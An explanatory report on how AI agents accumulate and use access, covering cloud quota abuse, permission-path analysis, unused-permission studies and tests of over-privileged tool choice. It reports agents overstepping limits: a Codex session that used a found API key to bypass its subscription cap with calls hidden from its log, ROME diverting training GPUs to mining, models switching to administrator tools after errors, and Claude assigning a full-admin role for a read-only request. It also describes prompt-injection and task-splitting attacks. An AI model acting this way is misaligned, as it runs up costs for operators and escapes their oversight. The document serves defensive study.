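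Two members of Microsoft's threat intelligence team contributed to the entry, so it may draw on the same cases as a 2023 article in which Microsoft described attackers mining cryptocurrency in hijacked cloud accounts. Mining loses money for anyone who pays for the machines, because it uses so much computing power, and some victims were charged more than $300,000. Some attackers first raised the victim's quota of processor cores, in some cases up to a month before they started any machines. Microsoft notes that this was risky for the attackers because quota increases are reviewed. Attackers without permission to raise the quota used whatever quota was left, often exhausting it in several regions.

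Microsoft doesn't say how many attackers took each route, but its incident responders treat unexpected quota increases as one of the first signs to look for, which suggests that such increases come up fairly often. Microsoft also advises customers to limit unused quota.

The advice about unused quota fits a more recent campaign, which began in November 2025. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attackers who logged in with stolen credentials, looked up how many machines the account was allowed to run, and had mining software working within ten minutes. They set up groups that could each grow to 999 machines, then started more machines individually to use up the rest of the quota. AWS mentions no request for an increase. The attackers used the existing limits, including any that the victims had raised for a good reason and no longer needed.

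A human reviewer doesn't always stop a bad request. In May 2025, according to Wiz's *From Compromised Keys to Phishing Campaigns*, an attacker stole a key to a company's AWS account and wanted to use Amazon's bulk email service. New customers of this service can send only 200 emails a day, and only to addresses they have verified. The attacker asked AWS to lift these limits, giving a generic explanation and the website of a construction company unconnected to the victim. AWS support approved the request. The account could then send 50,000 emails a day to anyone, and the attacker used it to send phishing messages about tax forms.

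That approval raised a quota 250-fold. It also let the account write to strangers, which it couldn't do before and which looks much more like a new permission. The review had failed to stop the attacker, but narrow permissions then did. When the attacker tried to open a support case to ask for an even higher quota, the stolen key didn't have permission to open one, and an attempt to add that permission also failed.

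Wiz describes another group that faced the same email restrictions. While it waited for a quota increase, the group sent its phishing messages through WorkMail, a different Amazon service with lighter checks. A low quota on one service is of limited use if the same account can do the job through another.

### What agents have done with spare capacity

The best-known incidents include no comparable case of an agent obtaining a higher quota and then causing harm with it. In the three incidents below, agents used far more capacity than anyone intended, but the published accounts mention no quota request. These incidents are evidence of what can happen when the capacity is already available.

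In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, which draws on an account by the network engineer Lan Tian, says the agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each. It then applied the same setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the scan.

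A quota would have worked better here than a budget. AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, so a spending alert may arrive after the money is gone, whereas a quota blocks a machine when the agent tries to start it. If the account's limit had been below 48 processors, AWS would have refused to start the first of the five machines. The operator had evidently never needed such machines before, so the lower limit wouldn't have interfered with its usual work.

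The agent in the second case did hit a limit. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum describes splitting a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. The user told each session to keep working until its share was complete. One session used up the user's subscription allowance, then wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's paid API instead, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and cost about $453.

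The user had forbidden the agent to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't mentioned the paid API, having never planned to use it. The agent had started separate programs that made the API calls, so the calls didn't appear in its own request log, and the user discovered them on the billing page. The bill for July came to $812.47, despite a monthly spending limit of $600. This is one person's report, though it is detailed and includes excerpts from the session and billing records. The subscription limit applied to only one way of reaching OpenAI's models, and the API key in the folder gave the agent another. Raising or lowering that limit would have changed when the agent ran out of its subscription allowance, but wouldn't have removed its access to the key.

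The third case comes from Alibaba, which was training an agent model called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the model, reports that the agent diverted GPU capacity from training to cryptocurrency mining, though nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall gave the first sign when it flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns typical of mining. The team initially suspected an ordinary problem, such as a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred, so the researchers compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

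ROME mined on GPUs that the company had already assigned to its training. A lower GPU quota would have prevented this only if it had been too low for the training as well.

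## How can harmless approvals add up to a dangerous one?

After a year of use, an agent may have a shared drive, a group membership, an email account and a higher quota, each granted through a separate request, perhaps by a different approver. The harm it could cause depends on the combination, which none of the approvers had to consider.

In this invented example, a company sets up an agent to sort customers' support tickets. At launch, the agent can read only the ticket queue and a folder of past reports. Over the next few months, the company approves four requests.

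| Request | What the agent can newly reach | Reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to a shared drive | The drive, a stored key, the production database, its backups | 6 |
| Membership of a group, to read the wiki | The wiki, the build pipeline, an administrator account | 9 |
| Outgoing email | Email to any address | 10 |
| Virtual-machine quota raised from 8 to 64 | Nothing new, but eight times the capacity | 10 |

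Someone had left a service account's key on the drive, and that account can read the production database and its backups. The wiki group also has write access to the build pipeline, the software that assembles and installs the company's programs, because developers once used the same group for both. The pipeline runs under an administrator account, so any instructions the agent adds to it run with administrator permissions. The quota covers the machines the pipeline starts.

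Each request names one new item, but the four requests added four, three, one and zero items to what the agent can reach. An approver who added up the requests would count five items and a larger quota, and would miss half of the ten items the agent can reach. Even ten is a rough figure, because it counts the administrator account as one item, though that account may open most of the company's systems.

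### Reach as a graph

The example is easier to follow as a graph. Each account, file, credential and machine is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever access to the first gives access to the second. The agent's reach is every point it can get to by following arrows.

Approving a request usually adds one arrow, and the agent can then reach everything beyond it. The agent's reach also grows when somebody adds an arrow further along, for example by saving another key on the shared drive.

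Removing access has a similar complication. If the administrator account can also open the production database, the agent can still reach the database after losing the shared drive. Somebody would have to find and close both routes.

An agent sometimes needs two permissions together to reach something. Suppose one folder holds an encrypted backup and a page in another system holds its password. An agent with access to only one of them can't read the backup, so a careful approver could trace everything that either request would allow on its own and find nothing wrong. Once the agent has access to both, it can read the backup.

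### Why the combination matters apart from the count

Outgoing email added only one item to the invented agent's reach, but it gave the agent an easy way to send the customer database to a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for this kind of danger. It concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all language models, and lists three properties that together let an attacker exploit it:

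- The agent processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company must use another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, if it has no private data, or if it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

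The hypothetical agent has processed untrustworthy input since launch because it reads messages from customers. Access to the shared drive gave it private data. Membership of the wiki group then let it change the build pipeline, so it had all three properties before anyone requested email access. An approver who looked only at the requests would have noticed the problem no earlier than the email request, and only after realising that the drive held something private.

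Which approval is the dangerous one depends on the order of the requests. If the company had approved email first, the agent would have had two of the properties, and the shared drive would have added the last one. The same email request can therefore be acceptable for one agent and dangerous for another, so an approver needs to know what the agent can already reach.

Taking one property away from an agent may not help until the session ends. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out that information stays in the agent's context, the text the model is working from, after the agent loses access to the source. An agent that has lost access to the customer database can still email what it read there. They therefore propose counting a property until the company discards the session's context, and giving a higher penalty to access that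 brings an agent closer to a forbidden combination. Meta allows an agent to change properties within a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, the agent could browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Bounded Agents, one of the newer systems that Zhou and Zhang review, keeps a history of the session to reject prohibited combinations of actions.

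Meta says the rule is no substitute for least privilege. One of its examples is a coding agent that works on production systems and reads only trusted material. The agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a production system by mistake.

Some experimental evidence suggests that checking pieces separately misses what they add up to. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites a study by Kothamasu and colleagues that split harmful tasks into parts that looked benign and gave each part to a language model in a separate session. The models refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the complete tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the divided ones. These were requests for help, not for access, but a reviewer who sees one access request at a time has the same difficulty.

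Attacks that build up slowly have been tested less. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that accumulate over several sessions.

### How small error rates accumulate

Even careful approvers occasionally make a serious mistake, such as granting access to a drive that contains a powerful key. Suppose this happens in 2 percent of grants, the mistakes are independent, and nobody removes any access. The chance that an agent's first 50 grants are all sound is then 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one is a serious mistake.

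The 2 percent is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on approvers being careless. At 1 percent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 grants is still about 39 percent. To keep that chance under 5 percent, approvers could make only about one mistake per thousand grants.

Real mistakes are probably not independent. An approver who misunderstands one role may grant it twenty times. If mistakes cluster like this, fewer agents have a mistaken grant, but those that do tend to have several. The error rate may also rise as an agent collects access, because each new grant can combine with more existing access.

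Removing old grants greatly lowers the chance that an agent holds a bad one at any given time. If the agent makes its 50 requests over time but never holds more than five grants at once, the chance that at least one of the five is a serious mistake is about 10 percent. The chance that it has held a bad grant at some point is still 64 percent, but the agent will have held it for less time.

### Can software work out where access will lead?

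Approvers would make fewer of these mistakes if each request came with a list of everything it would let the agent reach. Computer scientists studied whether a program could produce such a list long before AI agents existed. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described a "minimum tolerable situation" in which a person about to give away a right can tell whether it could spread further, to people who shouldn't have it.

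Their model is a table with a row for each account or program and a column for each thing it might act on, including other accounts. Each cell lists rights, such as read or own. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys accounts and files. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another account the right to read it.

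A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't have it. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can make that right leak. Nearly every useful system would fail this test because an owner can always share a file, so the analyst first leaves out the people trusted not to misuse their rights.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a starting table is safe. They built an access system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes an account, and each account owns the next. An account's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. Each step of the machine becomes a command. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its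 final state. A general test for leaks would therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

The endless tape requires an unlimited supply of new accounts. If commands can't create anything, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning no known method stays fast as such systems grow. A real company has finitely many accounts, so the practical obstacle is the time a search would take.

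The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular company's system or a restricted family of systems. Harrison and colleagues said that people who verify operating systems would have to work on such cases. They had an algorithm for one family, in which each command performs a single operation, but admitted that this family was too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the earlier paper's analysis of how hard that family is to check, and found another in its method for converting one version of the safety question into another. Neither error was in the proof of the main theorem.

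### A restricted case with a fast answer

A more useful restriction, the take-grant model, replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that even simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments about them often overlook something. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published a method for deciding security in the model whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

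Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the rules. The model distinguishes subjects, such as users, which can act, from objects, such as files, which can't. A subject can do four things:

- **Take:** if it has the "take" right over something, it can acquire any right that thing has.
- **Grant:** if it has the "grant" right over something, it can pass on any right of its own to it.
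- **Create:** it can make a new subject or object and give itself rights over it.
- **Remove:** it can give up rights of its own.

If an agent has the take right over the pipeline's account, and that account can read the database, the agent can take the right to read the database. Two cooperating subjects can also pass rights in either direction along a take or grant link, whichever of them holds it, by creating a new object between them. A program can therefore determine whether the agent could ever read the database by checking only whether some account already can and whether a suitable chain of take and grant links connects that account to the agent. It doesn't have to try every sequence of actions, even though subjects can create unlimited new objects.

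The answer assumes that every subject along the chain cooperates. This is pessimistic for employees, most of whom would refuse to help a thief, but more reasonable for agents, because one malicious document could get several of them to cooperate.

An agent can also obtain information without any right to its source. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) added rules for this to the take-grant model. If a finance agent reads the payroll and writes a summary in a folder that the support agent can read, the support agent learns about salaries without gaining access to the payroll. A search that follows only rights would miss this transfer.

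### Tools that search cloud permissions for paths

Several tools now search a company's cloud settings for such paths. Hu, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) describe one for AWS in *TAC*. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand and wrote 219 templates for the ways permissions can pass from one account, role, group or service to another. For example, an account may join a group, assume a role, run code as another service or reset another account's password.

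TAC represents the company's settings as a graph and passes permissions along every open link until nothing changes. It then checks whether the account under investigation has gained a permission that opens another link, and repeats the process. The search must eventually stop because it only adds permissions and there are a finite number of them. On the largest real configuration tested, with 251 entities and 27,939 connections, the search took less than 40 seconds.

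Hu and colleagues compared TAC with three existing tools on cases that each contained a known path to a permission the account shouldn't have been able to get. The table shows the share of these paths that each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real companies' cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
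| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

Both real cases involved paths of at least five steps. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for a short list of known patterns, while PMapper follows only some kinds of link. The results are good evidence that the older tools miss long paths, although two real cases are too few to estimate how often. TAC's perfect score is less informative because a language model wrote the synthetic cases, partly from the same AWS documentation that the templates came from. A kind of path missing from that documentation would probably be missing from the tests too.

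A path that such a tool finds is a real problem, because anyone can check its steps. If it finds none, there may still be a path that its templates don't cover, since AWS keeps adding services and someone has to write templates for them. A search with incomplete information misses more paths. A second version of TAC, for outside auditors, asks the customer about individual permissions instead of reading all the settings. It missed 57 percent of the synthetic paths when it could ask ten questions, and 27 percent when it could ask a hundred.

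Hu and colleagues suggest running TAC on every change before it takes effect. In the invented company, this could have shown the approver of the wiki request that joining the group leads to an administrator's permissions, provided that the group, the pipeline and the administrator account were all in AWS. The search wouldn't have found the key on the shared drive, because AWS's access settings don't record what people save in documents. To find the key, the company would also have to scan the drive for credentials and add them to the graph.

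These tools check what an agent could do. Franco and Gershenson proved that no algorithm can predict what an agent will do for every agent that can run programs. They consider an agent that runs some program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous would require knowing whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is again PSPACE-complete. This is a reason to rely on limits to access. If there really is no path from an agent to the database, no program the agent runs can read it.

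### When agents influence or approve one another

Suppose the invented company now lets a second agent approve routine requests. The support agent writes the reason for each request, and the approving agent reads it. The support agent isn't permitted to approve requests, but it can affect the decision through what it writes. If a customer's message has misled the support agent, the customer can affect the decision too.

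Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such arrangements before a company puts them into use. The model first measures how far apart two resources are in the company. It arranges resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between resources a and b is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive resource. In Parisel's invented company, F is 1.75 for the most distant pairs. With that value, two resources in the same team are about 0.014 apart. A resource in Finance and one in Engineering, both within the Operations division, are about 0.22 apart, and resources in different divisions are 0.875 apart.

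Each step up the tree multiplies the distance between two files by four, so sensitivity can never outweigh the number of steps. Two harmless files in different divisions are farther apart than two secret files in the same team. The formula therefore measures how widely access spreads across a company, not how much damage that access could do.

The model then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as a two-way link because a reply can carry instructions back. An arrow also requires the distance between the two agents' access to reach a threshold that the company chooses. For agents that share a file or queue, that distance is the greatest one between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself,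 plus everything that can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through others.

Parisel looks for two dangerous arrangements that involve an approving agent. In "authorization composition", an agent can approve access for another agent and also influence how that agent uses it. In "decision manipulation", the agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it, as in the support example. Parisel also looks for connected agents whose combined access covers areas the company wants to keep separate. Under the model, a company must avoid all three arrangements, explicitly allow every arrow, and limit how widely each agent's effective autonomy spreads. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly requires companies to record and limit every transfer of authority between agents, and to have enforceable rules about what agents may learn by combining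 data.

In Parisel's example of decision manipulation, one agent writes evidence into a review queue, and an approving agent reads it and decides whether to release a file. Both stay within the limit on how widely a single agent's access may spread, so checking them separately finds nothing wrong. The model flags the pair because the first agent can influence its own approver.

But the model detects this only because the approving agent can also read an engineering policy, which puts the pair about 0.22 apart, exactly at the threshold Parisel chose. If the approving agent could read only the review queue, the greatest distance would be about 0.055. The model would then draw no arrow and report no problem, although the first agent could influence the decision just as easily. A company could lower the threshold to catch such cases, but it would then have more arrows to review. For approvals,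 it would be safer to check every agent that can write to an approver, whatever the distance.

Parisel says an arrow shows only possible influence, not that data has moved between the agents, that one can command the other, or that anyone could carry out the whole sequence. The model doesn't include timing or the order of steps. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because both concern the same resource. The model also doesn't measure quantity, so raising the invented company's quota from 8 machines to 64 wouldn't change any distances.

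The paper tests the model only on its invented company, so it doesn't show how many real problems the model would find or how many false alarms it would raise. A company using the model must also supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and a list of which approvals unlock which resources. If nobody has noticed that the wiki group can write to the build pipeline, the model will be missing that link.

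## How much access goes unused, and do AI agents use it?

Researchers usually estimate excess access by comparing the permissions an account holds with the ones it used over the past 60 or 90 days. The published studies agree that accounts use only a small share of their permissions, although the percentages depend heavily on what each study counted. Most of the accounts belonged to people or conventional software, so the figures indicate how much unused access an AI agent could inherit, but not whether it would use any of it.

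### Cloud accounts

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) draws on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations. More than 90 percent of accounts used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Microsoft also presented this as "95% of permissions are unused", which doesn't follow, because the 90 percent is a share of accounts and the 95 percent is a share of permissions.

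The successor, Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, drew on more than 500 assessments and found that only 1 percent of permissions were in use. More than 60 percent of accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. More than half of all accounts were what Microsoft calls super admins, which can perform every operation on every resource.

Percentages this low partly reflect how many permissions exist. Microsoft counted over 40,000 across the three main clouds, so an administrator who held them all would have to use more than 400 to reach 1 percent. Few jobs involve that many kinds of operation. The 1 percent figure is good evidence that companies hand out administrator roles freely, but weaker evidence of how much of a narrow role goes unused.

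Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covers 209 million accounts and states that 2 percent of 51,000 permissions were used. The report describes the 51,000 as permissions granted to those accounts, but Microsoft described them in a forum post as permissions that customers can grant. If the forum post is right, the 2 percent could mean that customers together used only about 1,000 kinds of permission. That isn't comparable with an average account's 1 percent, so usage may not have doubled.

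The total of 51,000 was also 22 percent higher than in 2022. Cloud providers add permissions when they launch new services, and an account with full administrator access gets the new ones automatically, even if nobody files a ticket.

Unit 42 used a much stricter definition of excess. Its *Identity and Access Management* (2022) analysed 680,000 users, roles and service accounts at more than 200 organisations and found that 99 percent had excess permissions, meaning at least one permission that had gone unused for 60 days. The 99 percent doesn't measure how large the excess was, because an account that used 499 of its 500 permissions would count the same as one that used none.

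Unit 42 found that ready-made policies from cloud providers granted 2.5 times as many permissions, on average, as custom policies that customers wrote themselves. The difference was larger on AWS, where ready-made policies granted an average of 2,320 permissions and custom ones granted 491 or 634, depending on the type. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the averages were 2,318 and 1,317. Ready-made policies made up 87 percent of policies on Azure and 43 percent on AWS. Custom policies reduce the excess, but accounts still used less than 4 percent of the permissions in every type of policy, including the custom ones.

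In 2024 Sonrai Security, which sells software for restricting cloud permissions, found that 92 percent of accounts with sensitive permissions hadn't used those permissions in 90 days, and that 61 percent of all accounts were unused. The sample was 25 large enterprises, according to Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud*. A later Sonrai Security post, *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, stated the first finding much more broadly. The original figure counts accounts rather than permissions, and covers only the use of sensitive permissions over 90 days.

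### Employees and automated builds

The most recent of these studies, Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), covers employees' use of business software. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and the data-security company Cyera analysed the 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. The workers used 4 percent of those permissions in 90 days.

Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once, so someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one has fully used that permission. Four percent is very low for such a generous definition, but much of the unused access belongs to people who rarely use the software. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Active workers used 17 percent of their permissions.

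For an agent that works in one application on behalf of a regular user, the 17 percent figure better indicates how much of the agent's inherited access that user needs. The 4 percent figure is closer for an agent that can log in to every application its user can, including those the user has forgotten about. Oso also found that workers opened 9 percent of the individual records they could reach. Thirty-one percent of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

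Automated software builds also have more access than they need. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, lets developers write workflows that test and publish programs automatically. A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, cited in Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic least privilege, found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Like Unit 42's 99 percent, this is the share with any excess access, however small.

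*Granite* (2025) explains one cause. GitHub sets permissions for a whole workflow or for a job within it, so every step gets the permissions that any step needs. In the paper's example, a step that only has to list changed files can also edit pull requests (proposed changes to the code) because its job has that permission. If the developer specifies no permissions, the workflow gets the repository's defaults, which can include write access to most things. The paper also describes an attack in which a malicious step took its job's token and used the token's write permission to publish stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

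### Does unused mean unneeded?

A 90-day study can count access as excess even though the company needs it. A study that runs from July to September would include the ledger access an accountant uses only to close the books each January. It would also include permission to restore the company's backups after a fire, which should go unused in most years.

The companies Sonrai studied blocked sensitive permissions that nobody had used and let staff ask for them back. The average company, with more than 11,000 accounts, then had six requests in 90 days to restore a permission or revive an unused account. This suggests that staff and software rarely needed what the companies had blocked. But the follow-up was as short as the original study, so it would miss the same yearly tasks. Sonrai also sells the product that did the blocking.

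Most of the other reports also come from companies that sell a remedy. Microsoft's first report promoted a tool for removing excess permissions, and Oso, Cyera and Unit 42's parent company sell security products too. Their samples may be unusual, though it's hard to say in which direction. Organisations that agree to a risk assessment may already suspect a problem, but Oso describes its sample as companies that already take security seriously, which would make the average company worse. The GitHub study came from an academic conference, not a vendor, and it also found excess nearly everywhere. It seems fairly safe to conclude that most access goes unused, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

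### Too broad at the start, or growing?

All of these studies compare access with use at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish permission creep from an initial grant that was too broad.

Microsoft's reports include a "Permissions Creep Index", which combines the number of high-risk permissions an account isn't using with the number of resources the account can access. Despite its name, the index doesn't measure growth, so an account that received an administrator role this morning would already score badly.

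There is indirect evidence for both explanations. Ready-made cloud roles and GitHub's defaults grant too much access from the start. In 2021, Microsoft found that more than 85 percent of organisations using Azure had accounts with excessive permissions left over from finished projects. This shows that organisations fail to remove access, but not that the accounts had gained access since they were set up.

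Between the 2021 and 2023 reports, the share of software accounts that were inactive rose from over 40 percent to over 80 percent, while the share of Google Cloud projects with a service account in the Owner or Editor role fell from over 80 percent to over 60 percent. Microsoft assessed a different group of organisations each time, so either change could reflect the new sample rather than a trend.

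Measuring creep requires following the same accounts over time and recording when each one gained, last used and lost each permission. A company could do this for its own agents to learn whether to focus on the roles it assigns at launch or on later requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and a user who tires of this can write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

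These rules grant standing access. The figure counts users who have written at least one rule, so it shows how fast the practice of writing them is spreading, but not how much access each agent has gained.

Many of the rules are also very broad. One example Anthropic gives is a rule that allows any Python command, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user's account can. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

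In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions, the default on several plans. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in this mode, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Whether agents use the spare access

Unused access tends to last because nothing happens to draw attention to it. Oso argues that agents will change this. In an earlier version of its report, Oso claimed that agents "routinely check and test all available capabilities", but gave no data. The later version has an example, which Oso labels illustrative, of an agent reading every record it can reach within seconds.

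In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower question of whether an agent picks a powerful tool when a more limited one would do. They built 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. Three of the tools make the change through the normal HR process, with its checks and logs. The other three have far more authority. For example, one writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once.

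Any of the six tools can complete the task, so an agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this for each scenario. Each limited tool returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it, such as a notice that the HR system is down for maintenance, but works on the second call. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count its choice as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three limited ones.

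Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Models most often chose tools that used administrator authority or skipped a safety check. They were less likely to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than the task required.

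In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Some rates were close to the originals, but Llama's fell from 55.9 to 12.9 percent and DeepSeek-v3.2's from 31.8 to 18.6 percent. The rerun included four of the six models that were originally above 30 percent, and only two of those four were still above it. The order of the tools and the way the models ran had changed, so the rates evidently depend on such details as well as on the model.

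The rerun also recorded when each agent used a powerful tool. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model did so without any added instruction.

| Model | On its first call | Before trying all three limited tools | At any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
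| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

Most models almost always chose a limited tool before an error occurred, but were more likely to choose a powerful one afterwards. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1 percent of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1 percent. They didn't run this version on the five larger models, but the original results for GPT-5.2 show the same pattern. It chose a powerful tool 5 times at first, 13 times after trying one limited tool, and 35 times after trying two.

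The original measure makes some models look more restrained than they are. Kimi K2.5 has a rate of 18 percent in the second column, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 percent of scenarios, usually after each of the three limited tools had failed once. It could have finished the task by repeating any of the three calls, and nothing in the errors indicated a lack of permission. Still, an employee might reasonably switch to a powerful tool after three errors.

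Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9 percent of tasks by any means. In most scenarios it tried each limited tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem. A security team would probably be happy with that, but the team that wanted the work done might request broader access for the agent, even though retrying would have been enough.

These results suggest that an agent leaves spare access alone until its usual method fails, and they don't support the claim that agents test everything they can do. If agents do behave this way, a company that checks which permissions its agent has used in the past 90 days may see no problem, and then find the agent using a permission it hadn't used before when the file server goes down.

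It is less clear how often this would happen in a real company. The test gives the agent the powerful tools and describes what they do, whereas an agent with an old service account may not know what the account can reach. The tools and errors were also simulated, and the models are no longer the newest. For example, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5 when Parkinson and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6.

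### Can training or instructions prevent it?

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to help much. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. It worked well on a separate test of harmful tasks, where one model's score fell from 67.4 to 10.5 percent and the other's from 41.9 to 6.7 percent. But the first model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent, and the second's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. This makes sense, because the tasks in the 544 scenarios are harmless, so there is nothing to refuse.

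Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of choosing the limited tool, then rewarded them for completing simulated tasks with it. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27 percent and barely changed its scores on general tests.

Parkinson and colleagues tried two methods that a company could use without retraining a model. One was an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. The other was a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices on every model with much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response time, which have nothing to do with privilege, didn't reduce them on any model.

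On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B normally tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three limited tools before switching to the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and published the article. This combination raised the share of tasks that the model finished without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

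Even then, it used a powerful tool in 39.3 percent of scenarios. The labels also always ranked the limited tools below the powerful ones, which a company's own labels might not do. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add alongside access limits but can't replace them.

### The request for billing access

An agent can also create excess access for others. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the assignment because the role didn't match the request.

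The request was narrow and sensible, so a manager reading it would have had no reason to object. The excess access appeared only when the agent turned the request into a role. If people at a company approve tickets and an agent carries them out, checking the ticket would miss the excess access. A person or program would have to compare the role with the ticket before the change took effect.

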